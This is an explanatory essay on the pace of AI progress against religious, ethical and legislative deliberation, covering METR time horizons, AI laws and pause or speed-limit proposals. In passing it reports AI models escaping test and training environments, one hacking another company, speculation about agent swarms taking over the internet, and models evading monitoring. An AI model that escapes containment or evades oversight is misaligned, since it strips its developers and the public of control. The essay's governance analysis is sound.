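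Long tasks are the hardest to measure because METR has few of them. In early 2026, it estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the margin of error as 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

Equal percentage increases in time horizon do not represent equal gains in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a system than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Doubling the horizon shows that a system has improved, but not that it is twice as intelligent.

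The most serious limitation is the choice of tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train systems by trial and error. METR has found that time horizons are growing exponentially in other fields too, but expects them to differ between kinds of work by factors of hundreds or thousands. It also found that systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

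AI models' judgement is improving from a low level. METR rated the test designs that models produced a year ago "clearly below the bar", and Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar".

The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks the chart badly misleads people about real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's AI use. Faisal reports that, for tasks AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the companies' figures imply horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The projections were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that the discrepancy was growing.

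Part of the difference comes from requiring 80 per cent success. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its systems completed about 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. By the 50 per cent standard, the horizon for OpenAI's own research is therefore probably a few hours. That is well short of a working week, but the improvement since March is large.

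Much of what concerns clergy can't be given a time horizon. A chaplain may spend three hours with a grieving family, but no program can mark the visit as a success or a failure. The choice of tasks is easier to defend for superintelligence, because Good's intelligence explosion would start with machines that design better machines, and much of that work is programming.

### Counting papers on religion and AI

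*Yapay Zeka ve Din Konulu Yayınların Bibliyometrik Analizi* (Ay and Tekin, 2024) counts academic publications on AI and religion. On 13 November 2024, Ay and Tekin searched all fields of Web of Science, a database of scholarly work, for "artificial intelligence" together with any word beginning "religio". They found 739 items, the earliest from 1990. Before 2016, there were usually fewer than 20 a year.

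| Year | Publications |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 11 |
| 2017 | 24 |
| 2018 | 35 |
| 2019 | 35 |
| 2020 | 80 |
| 2021 | 67 |
| 2022 | 105 |
| 2023 | 99 |
| 2024, to 13 November | 125 |

If the rest of 2024 continued at the same rate, the year's total would be about 144, six times the 2017 total. That is a doubling roughly every 2.7 years. The number fell slightly in 2023, even though that was the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Journals often take a year or more to review and publish an article, which may explain the fall but does not explain the sharp rise between 2019 and 2020, when few theologians could have expected ChatGPT.

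The search also picked up work that has little to do with theology. The total jumped to 41 in 2000, but 39 of those items came from one conference in Greece on natural language processing, a branch of computing. Common keywords include "deep learning" and "hate speech". But the search also missed a lot of religious thought. About 710 of the items are in English and only one is in Turkish, the language of the study. Sermons, fatwas and church resolutions do not appear in such databases.

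Nobody seems to have counted what share of this literature concerns AGI or superintelligence, but the keywords suggest that it is small. Neither "artificial general intelligence" nor "superintelligence" is among the 20 most common keywords. The last of those 20, "science fiction", appears nine times, so each term can be a keyword for at most nine of the 739 publications. Authors may discuss a subject without making it a keyword, though, and some may have used "transhumanism" instead, which appears 20 times.

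Work on Islam and AI has grown slightly faster. *A Thousand Minarets, A Million Parameters* (2026) searched Scopus, another scholarly database, for documents that combine AI or machine learning with terms such as maqasid, fiqh (Islamic jurisprudence), fatwa, halal and Islamophobia. It found 445 documents. The annual number rose from 36 in 2020 to 159 in 2025, doubling about every 28 months. Scholars in Muslim-majority countries, especially Indonesia, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, lead most of the research.

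The main themes are practical: processing the text of the Qur'an by computer, Islamic finance, halal tourism and supply chains, detecting Islamophobia, and the ethics and governance of AI. AGI is not among them. In *Reconfiguring Islamic Education in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sholahudin, Alifah and colleagues found 234 journal articles in Scopus on AI in Islamic education alone, some of which may also be in the larger count. A teacher deciding whether pupils may use a chatbot has far more to read than a jurist asked whether anyone may build a superintelligence, a question on which very little has been written.

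The number of papers therefore doubles every two or three years, while time horizons double every few months. The difference between these rates does not measure how much further ethics falls behind each year. Doubling the number of papers does not double moral understanding, and one good article on whether superintelligence is permissible would do more to close the gap than a hundred on halal tourism. A well-made argument also does not need repeating whenever a new model appears.

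### How long the laws took

| Law | Proposed | Signed | In force | From proposal to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 | 39 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

The date the European law came into force is misleading because most of its rules apply later. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, took effect in February 2025. Duties for companies that make general-purpose models followed in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine those companies until August 2026.

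Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, were also due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. Under that schedule, the rules for software that sorts job applications will take effect more than six and a half years after the original proposal.

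The long process had one advantage in that it gave legislators time to learn what they needed to regulate, as Collingridge's dilemma describes. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators worked out most of the rules for these models after ChatGPT appeared. If they had finished in 2022, the law would have hardly dealt with the most important kind of AI.

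California's figure rises from 12 months to 23 if the count starts with SB 1047, a stricter bill that state legislators introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed that September. In New York, the version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it, but changes the governor negotiated moved the date to January 2027.

All three laws cover the most capable models. The European Union requires their makers to assess and reduce large-scale risks. California and New York require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control. None of the three laws bans building a superintelligence or requires developers to get permission first.

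### From *Antiqua et nova* to *Magnifica Humanitas*

The Vatican published its doctrinal note on AI in January 2025 and Leo XIV's encyclical in May 2026, about 16 months later. If time horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/d) over t months.

- With a doubling every 3.6 months, 16 months contain 4.4 doublings, so horizons grow about 22-fold.
- With a doubling every seven months, 16 months contain 2.3 doublings, so horizons grow about fivefold.

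METR's measurements from the period fit the faster rate better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released four weeks after the note, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, a 14-fold increase. Given the margin of error for Opus 4.6, the increase could be anywhere from sixfold to almost 80-fold.

Even if the true figure is 22, the note's central claim was not obsolete by the time the encyclical appeared. The claim is that human dignity does not depend on ability, so a patient in a coma has the same dignity whether the best AI system can do 50 minutes' worth of programming or a week's worth. Progress in AI between January 2025 and May 2026 had no bearing on whether that claim was true. Leo also repeated the note's view that machines do not understand what they produce, so he evidently did not think that their progress had refuted it.

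Claims about AI's capabilities go out of date. The note says that AI cannot "currently" reproduce moral discernment, and a reader in 2026 would need evidence about moral reasoning in particular to check whether that still holds. The growth in time horizons cannot settle this, because METR's main tasks test programming, and a system might improve 22-fold at programming without improving at all in moral discernment.

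Some of the note's judgements combine a value with a fact, such as its ranking of deliberate misuse above the theoretical risks of AI. That ranking depends partly on how close anyone is to building a system that people cannot control, so faster progress is a good reason to review it, even if the values behind it stay the same.

Claims about dignity last largely because no evidence could count against them, but that is no more an objection to them than to the claim that slavery is wrong, which has not gone out of date since 1888. A better objection is that a text can remain true and still fail to answer the question people now face. The note would have said too little about machines that nobody can control even if AI had not improved after its publication.

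### The gap at each stage

Religious and ethical attention hardly lags behind technical progress. Turing and others noticed the problem of superintelligence decades in advance, and British evangelicals took up the latest extinction warning within two weeks. The Lifeway survey found less interest among congregations. A gap could still open because bishops, legislators and other outsiders can respond only to what companies disclose. Newsroom America describes METR's November study of whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic as "heavily redacted".

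The analysis is stronger on some questions than on others. Secular writers had set out the problem of controlling advanced AI by 2014, and theologians had good accounts of human dignity before that. There is still little religious work on control, and the growth in publications is not clearly reducing the shortage. Ay and Tekin found that "image of God" and "robots" were typical keywords in earlier years, while "deep learning", "hate speech" and "covid-19" are newer. Scholars are writing more about AI, but their focus is, if anything, moving towards its present uses.

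Official positions on AI in general are coming faster. Nearly five years passed between the Rome Call and the Vatican's note, but only 16 months between the note and the encyclical, and the Church now has a permanent commission. There has been much less movement on superintelligence. The 2025 red line came from individual leaders, and neither the Vatican nor the Southern Baptist Convention has formally decided whether anyone may build superintelligence. Those who believe that AGI arrived in September 2026 can already say the churches are late in responding to it. The churches still have time to take a position on superintelligence before it arrives, though nobody knows how much.

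Binding rules are the furthest behind. Legislators are taking fewer months to pass them. California and New York both took less time than the European Union's 39 months, even if California's count starts with the vetoed bill. But the technology is also changing more each month. At the older doubling time of seven months, horizons grew nearly 50-fold while the European Union was making its law. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would grow about tenfold in California's 12 months and almost 70-fold in New York's 22. By that measure, California has narrowed the gap but New York has not, even though it took little more than half as long as the European Union.

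These multiples matter less for a law that does not depend on what a model can do. The European and Californian laws identify the most capable models mainly by how much computing power developers used to train them, so the rules automatically cover any new model that crosses the threshold. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold.

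## Would slowing AI development give deliberation time to catch up?

Gary Marchant thought society could close the gap either by slowing technology or by governing it faster, but he had little hope of slowing it. Since 2023, campaigners, religious leaders and eventually the heads of AI companies have still proposed ways to slow AI. Their proposals differ in what would stop, who would enforce the halt and what would end it.

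| Proposal | What would stop | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The companies, or governments if the companies refused | The passing of at least six months |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
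| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet, since the signatories want the means to slow AI later | Governments, starting with the United States | Not specified |
| OpenAI's capability limits, November 2026 | Progress beyond each agreed level of capability | Not specified | Evidence of adequate safeguards, after which a higher limit applies |

### From a pause to a speed limit

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI systems. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 30,000, wanted AI companies to use the pause to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. No company agreed to pause.

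The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* would not restrict existing AI. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the day the statement was released. They included the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the Franciscan Paolo Benanti. Hardin reports that Moore called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denied that the statement was a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. His description is fair only if developers could realistically meet the conditions.

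In an American poll that the institute released with the statement, 64 per cent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but some of the 95 per cent may want a regulated race or have no opinion.

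In July 2026, employees of the AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Days earlier, an unreleased OpenAI model had reportedly escaped from its test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, and Christian (2026), in *Experts*, reported close to 1,400 by late September. They include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories believe society may need "the option to buy time" (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). "Pacing the Frontier" asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI, so someone could sign it without wanting a slowdown now.

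Amodei soon came to favor a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for one because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet. He proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to admitting outside evaluators.

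Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and recommends legal speed limits instead. In June, Anthropic had been more open to a pause, calling for a global agreement to pause temporarily or at least slow down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

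On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They added that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That criticism is fair if each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if an independent body judges them.

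### How would anyone measure the limit?

Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had proposed it a few days earlier and published OpenAI's figures. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. If that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. A limit would therefore be a minimum perplexity, and companies would agree not to train a model below it until they could monitor AI well enough.

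Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but found three problems with relying on this one. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details:

1. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model but scores 137 on a general scale of ability, compared with 149 for o3. A perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
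2. Companies could cheat at almost no cost by changing the training so that the model predicts text worse without becoming less capable.
3. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover agree in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that companies could game the perplexity measure. They think a limit based on it would be good but "less good than other pacing proposals".

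Even a limit that everyone obeyed would slow AI only partly. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate that ability at a fixed perplexity still rises 52 per cent as fast as it does without a limit. The margin of error runs from 35 to 75 per cent, and Ivanov is unsure whether the leading companies' private models would behave the same way.

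If the growth of time horizons slowed in the same proportion, they would double about every seven months, the pace METR reported in March 2025, instead of every 3.6. This slowdown would help legislators considerably, but the technology would still be changing while they debated it.

### Philosophy with a deadline

Nick Bostrom used the phrase "philosophy with a deadline" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a way of choosing which questions to work on. He reasoned that the value of a discovery lies in people having it earlier than they otherwise would. If far better philosophers, human or artificial, may exist within decades, solving an ancient problem today brings the answer forward only a little. He concluded that philosophers should leave such problems for later and work on those that people have to solve before superintelligence arrives, because the answers affect whether its arrival goes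 well.

By this standard, theologians who write about AI have often chosen the wrong questions. The urgent ones are whether anyone may build a superintelligence and who has to consent. Whether a machine could have a soul can wait, provided that nobody builds a machine that might have one. A theologian could raise two objections that may be true but are not reasons to put the urgent questions second: people do not contemplate God in order to publish an answer before a machine does, and no machine could take over that work.

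Slowing AI would postpone Bostrom's deadline, and an agreed limit could also make it more predictable. Ethicists have never known whether they had five years or fifty. If a synod knew that no company would pass a certain threshold for three years, it could plan a study to finish in that time.

### The long reflection

William MacAskill and Toby Ord, philosophers who study humanity's long-term future, have a much longer delay in mind. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes three stages. Humanity first reaches "existential security", in which the risk of a catastrophe that destroys its future is low and stays low. It then begins what he calls the long reflection, spending as long as it needs, perhaps centuries or more, working out what kind of future would be best. It sets out to achieve that future only after the reflection is complete.

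People have been confident and wrong about moral questions before, as the popes were about slavery, but could later correct themselves. A civilisation that handed power to machines with fixed values, or settled other star systems under one set of laws, might be unable to correct a mistake. Ord thinks people should be sufficiently confident about where they are going before each irreversible step, since nothing is lost for ever by waiting in safety. Other activity could continue in the meantime, and most people could get on with their lives.

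The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a terrible idea in 2021. Preventing every group on Earth from taking an irreversible step would require something like a world government, and Hanson feared that such a government would never give up its power. Defenders of the long reflection can reply that the government would need to forbid only a few actions. But whoever decided which actions are irreversible could forbid almost anything, since even having children changes the future irreversibly.

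Critics also doubt that longer discussion would produce agreement. Christians and Muslims have debated the nature of God for fourteen centuries without agreeing. People may learn what is good partly by living in different ways, so a society that stopped experimenting might have less to reflect on. MacAskill accepts much of this in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He thinks a full long reflection is unlikely and treats it as an ideal to approximate, in a world that preserves many cultures and ideas.

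Even people who consider their principles settled can need a long time to see what follows from them. Believers may object that they already know what human life is for, and a Catholic bishop would be unlikely to agree to treat human dignity as an open question for 500 years. But the Church took centuries to apply its teaching about dignity to slaves.

A ban on superintelligence would be a much smaller restriction than the one Hanson fears, and it could approximate the long reflection. But in Ord's plan, humanity achieves security before the long reflection begins. The campaigners want a delay partly to work out how to make AI safe, so they need others to comply before humanity has that security.

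### Would people use the time to deliberate?

Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have answered "what would you do with the extra time?" He compares studying alignment on the models of that period to studying human psychology by looking at bacteria. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument resembles Collingridge's dilemma, since people cannot study a technology's dangers before those dangers exist.

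Moral deliberation depends less than safety research on having advanced models to study. Researchers may need a deceptive model to study deception, but people can ask without one whether a company may risk other people's lives without their consent. Amodei mentions public deliberation as a further benefit of slowing down, but says only that more time for it would be good.

The aftermath of the 2023 letter is imperfect evidence, because the pause never took place. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his AI company, xAI, that July. Still, competitors took about a year to release a model that clearly surpassed GPT-4, so the public had something like a pause in the models it could use, although companies kept training new ones.

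People did deliberate during the six months proposed in the letter. The rabbis of Skver banned AI for their followers, the Southern Baptists passed their resolution, and seven companies promised the White House they would let outsiders test their models. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union discussed the most capable models at Bletchley Park in England. But these were mostly responses to ChatGPT and GPT-4, and some of the people involved might have lost interest if progress had stopped.

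Extra time alone didn't settle the question of superintelligence either. When Amodei called for embedded evaluators in September 2026, about 42 months had passed since the letter, seven times as long as the pause its signatories had requested. Companies still lacked the shared, independently audited safety rules that the pause was meant to produce, and no major church had decided whether anyone may build a superintelligence. A defender of pauses could reply that ethicists spent those months dealing with a stream of new products, which a real pause would have interrupted, and we can't rule this out from the history since 2023.

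Recombinant DNA research is a better test, because biologists did halt some of their experiments in 1974. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume, and the American government issued laboratory rules in 1976. The pause was productive because a specific group had a clear task. But the organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda. In June 1980, leaders of the main American Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organisations wrote to President Jimmy Carter to warn that nobody was examining the wider moral questions. A presidential commission reported on those questions in 1982. The scientists used the pause to make the work safer, and moral deliberation about its purpose came years later.

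A short pause in AI development might well have the same result. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment. The company's account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Training then resumed without live internet access. Engineers had time to improve the containment in those eleven days, but a legislature or synod would not have had time to meet.

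Developers can use the time as well. According to Lorica's (2026) summary in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Kaplan worries in his reply that companies held back by a limit would look for better ways to train models. AI might then advance in a single jump when the limit rose, and legislators who had spent two years studying the old systems would face quite different ones.

The time needed depends on the stage of response. Six months could be enough for a Southern Baptist resolution if the annual meeting fell within that period. Amodei's year or two would have been long enough for California's law or for the Vatican to follow its doctrinal note with an encyclical. It would have been too short for Britain's fertility law, which Parliament passed six years after the Warnock committee reported, and would be far too short for an Orthodox council.

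### The race between companies and countries

A company that slows down alone may lose to one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced.

Whether two countries are in this position depends on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose each values winning at 10, losing at 0, a joint slowdown at 6, and a catastrophe, which would strike both, at minus 10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

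- If racing carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a country whose rival slows down can expect 8 by racing and 6 by slowing down. It will race.
- If the chance is 30 per cent, it can expect 4 by racing and still 6 by slowing down. It will slow down.

At either level of risk, a country whose rival races does better by racing too. When the risk is high, each country does better by doing whatever the other does, so reliable verification could be enough to stop them both. When the risk is low, they would also need penalties for cheating. The numbers are invented, but they show why analysing the risk matters politically. Governments that came to believe the risk was high would find an agreement much easier to keep.

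Amodei's main objection to a full pause is that democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He would keep restricting China's access to chips while seeking cooperation on safety. If the restrictions preserve a lead, democracies can use part of it to proceed more cautiously, but only until China catches up. The restrictions also give China a reason to distrust the people proposing an agreement.

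President Donald Trump has been a more immediate obstacle. Christian reports that he told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he wanted to rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" and planned "to encourage it, not rein it in". The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had asked his government to support the international effort. A week after the speech, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary.

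Supporters of a slowdown can answer that the employees asked for tools, which take years to develop and which a later president could use. There has also been a little progress under the current president. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline on which the United States and China would report AI incidents. The two governments would need some such channel before they could agree to limit AI development, though the hotline itself would not limit it.

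### What would people lose by waiting?

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, more people would die if AI development were slowed. Moore distinguishes tools that cure diseases from machines that nobody can control. This distinction answers much of the objection, but a superintelligence might find cures that the tools would miss.

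About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of a little over eight billion. If a superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, then by a rough calculation delaying it by a year would mean the deaths of about three-quarters of one per cent of humanity. If we count only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. Anyone who shares Amodei's view that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk should therefore accept the delay, while anyone who expects the year to be wasted should reject it.

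Whether Bostrom favours delay depends on whose lives he counts. In a 2003 article he included all the people who might ever live, and concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. In a 2026 working paper he considered only people alive now. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and favoured moving fairly quickly, with a short pause near the end, when developers would have a system to study. Most religious traditions would reject either calculation if it allowed a company to risk people's lives without asking them.

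Stronger AI could also protect people from other AI. Pachocki, quoted in Willison (2026), considers the need for defensive systems the best argument for continuing to train much more capable models quickly, but he warns that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness". A defensive system that its developers cannot control would add to the danger, so his argument supports moving quickly only where developers have good reason to trust the new model.

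### Could anyone enforce a slowdown?

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then, because building it gets cheaper every year and more people are trying. All three have since become more sympathetic to restraint. Altman and Brockman now propose limits, and Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found his own company, signed "Pacing the Frontier".

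The most detailed reply to the objection is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the number of calculations anyone may use to train a model, and inspectors would track AI chips and check how they are used. Tracking chips is more practical than watching everyone, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make.

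However, this limit would have the same weakness as the computing thresholds in the European and Californian laws. The limit would have to fall as training became more efficient, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller computers. The proposal therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence. Policing what scientists study is much closer to the surveillance that Altman and his colleagues described. A slowdown of two or three years looks enforceable if the main governments want it, but a ban lasting centuries, as in the long reflection, would become more intrusive the longer it continued.

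### Who should set the pace?

Two Catholic experts welcomed the industry's appeals in September 2026. Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company Longbeard makes an AI system that answers questions from Church teaching, told Christian that the appeals were "reasonable" and "overdue". Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center and belongs to a Vatican working group on AI, thought people should respect the judgement of those closest to the technology. Neither was speaking for the Church, though their view fits the encyclical's defence of a slower pace.

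Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the people closest to the technology also have the most money at stake. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit agreed then could protect Anthropic's lead.

Green and Karpf each make a valid point. A warning that speed is dangerous deserves more weight when it comes from executives who profit from speed. But knowing how a model works does not qualify those executives to decide how much risk other people should bear, and they have an interest in the terms of any agreement. The 2023 letter would have left the companies and technical experts to write the safety rules. The *Statement on Superintelligence* makes public support a condition for developing superintelligence, so the public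 could refuse. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they do not name a body that could do so.

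## Can deliberation and rule-making be made faster?

Marchant's other option is faster governance. Its main attraction is that a legislature, a research funder or a church can change its own procedures without waiting for anyone else, whereas slowing AI requires agreement among rivals. Most of the proposed methods save time by taking some step earlier than usual, when people know less about the technology.

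### Soft law

In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), Marchant argues for soft law partly from experience. Fifteen years earlier, he had taken part in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, and by 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it. Soft law such as a code or standard needs no vote in a legislature and can apply across borders, and whoever wrote it can abandon it if it fails.

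A standard that organisations have only promised to follow gains force when a third party makes compliance a condition for something they need. Marchant's best example is stem cell research. The top journals publish only scientists who can show that they followed agreed standards, so ignoring the standards damages a career. Insurers can have a similar effect by refusing to cover companies that ignore the standards, and courts may eventually hold companies liable for harm they caused by departing from established practice.

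Most soft law on AI lacks that kind of backing. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 programmes and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that commitments were kept. Journals have little power over an AI company, which can build a leading model without publishing a paper. Marchant also expects trouble wherever a guideline would reduce profits, and a voluntary rule against building superintelligence could cost a company more than any other rule.

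Soft law can still prepare the way for binding rules. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris the following February. Several missed the deadline, and nobody could penalise them. But enough companies complied for such plans to become normal about 19 months before California's SB 53 made them compulsory. The law still lets each company decide in its own plan how much risk is acceptable, which was the main weakness of the voluntary version.

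### Ethical review before the product exists

Anticipatory governance, as the political scientist David Guston uses the term, starts in the laboratory and combines three activities: imagining several plausible futures for a technology, asking the public about them early, and having ethicists and social scientists work alongside the researchers. It doesn't require anyone to predict which future will happen, so it is a partial answer to Jonas and Collingridge, who both thought foresight was too weak to guide the control of technology. Responsible innovation, a closely related approach that Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out in 2013, also requires researchers to respond to what they learn, if necessary by changing direction or stopping.

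A British project on cooling the climate put this into practice. In 2011 its engineers planned to spray water from a hose attached to a balloon one kilometre up. The water was harmless, but they were testing equipment that might one day release particles to reflect sunlight. Their public funders required an independent panel to approve the trial first. The panel was satisfied that the trial was safe and legal but asked for more work on how people might eventually use the technology and what the public thought of it. The funders postponed the trial, and in May 2012 the project's leader cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a dispute over a patent application.

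Stanford University has applied a similar condition to AI research. Since 2020, researchers seeking certain university grants have had to describe the risks their work poses to society and discuss them with a panel before receiving the money. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported that 58 per cent of the researchers they surveyed in the first year thought the process had influenced the design of their project. That is encouraging, though researchers may overstate the influence of a panel that helps decide their funding.

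Both reviews worked because the reviewers could withhold money. The companies with the most advanced AI raise their own money, so a university panel cannot stop them that way. Investors could make their funding depend on a review, but they would be reviewing a project they hoped to profit from.

### Rules triggered by a capability

Legislators usually set a date for a rule to take effect, but they could instead make it apply as soon as an AI system reaches a certain level of ability. They would first identify a dangerous ability and a test for it, then decide what developers must do when a system passes the test. The moral argument would take place in advance, so only the testing would be left for later. European and Californian law already use similar thresholds, but these are based on the computing used to train a model rather than on what the model can do.

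AI companies have tried setting rules for themselves in advance. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that ties stricter safeguards to specified dangerous abilities. In May 2025 it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It therefore added tighter security against theft and filters to block dangerous answers. Anthropic applied these safeguards on the day it released the model, faster than any legislature could have acted.

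But the company wrote the rule, ran the tests and judged the results itself. About a week before the release, it also narrowed the security standard to exclude some threats from its own employees. The change may have been justified, but a developer that can revise a safeguard just before it applies is only loosely bound by it. For the rule to bind more firmly, an outside body would need to control both the threshold and the test.

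A trigger must also allow time to prepare. If a legislature needs 12 months to bring a law into force, as California did, and wants it ready before AI can complete tasks that take a person a working month (about 170 hours), the trigger must be met at least 12 months before AI reaches that point.

- If time horizons double every seven months, they grow 3.3-fold in a year, so legislators should start when the horizon reaches about 52 hours.
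- If they double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold, so legislators should start at 17 hours.

If the estimate that recent models can do a task that takes a person a working week is right, legislators who assume the faster rate should already have started. The measurement is also uncertain. If METR's horizons were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the largest systematic error in the reanalysis described earlier, legislators relying on them would start about four months too early or too late.

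Religious bodies could use the same approach. A synod could resolve now that its members should oppose any system that independent testers find able to evade shutdown. It would then not need to meet again when such a system appeared.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to reflect the population in traits such as age, sex and region. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question in small groups, and vote on recommendations. Because they do not need to win an election, they can take up subjects that politicians avoid.

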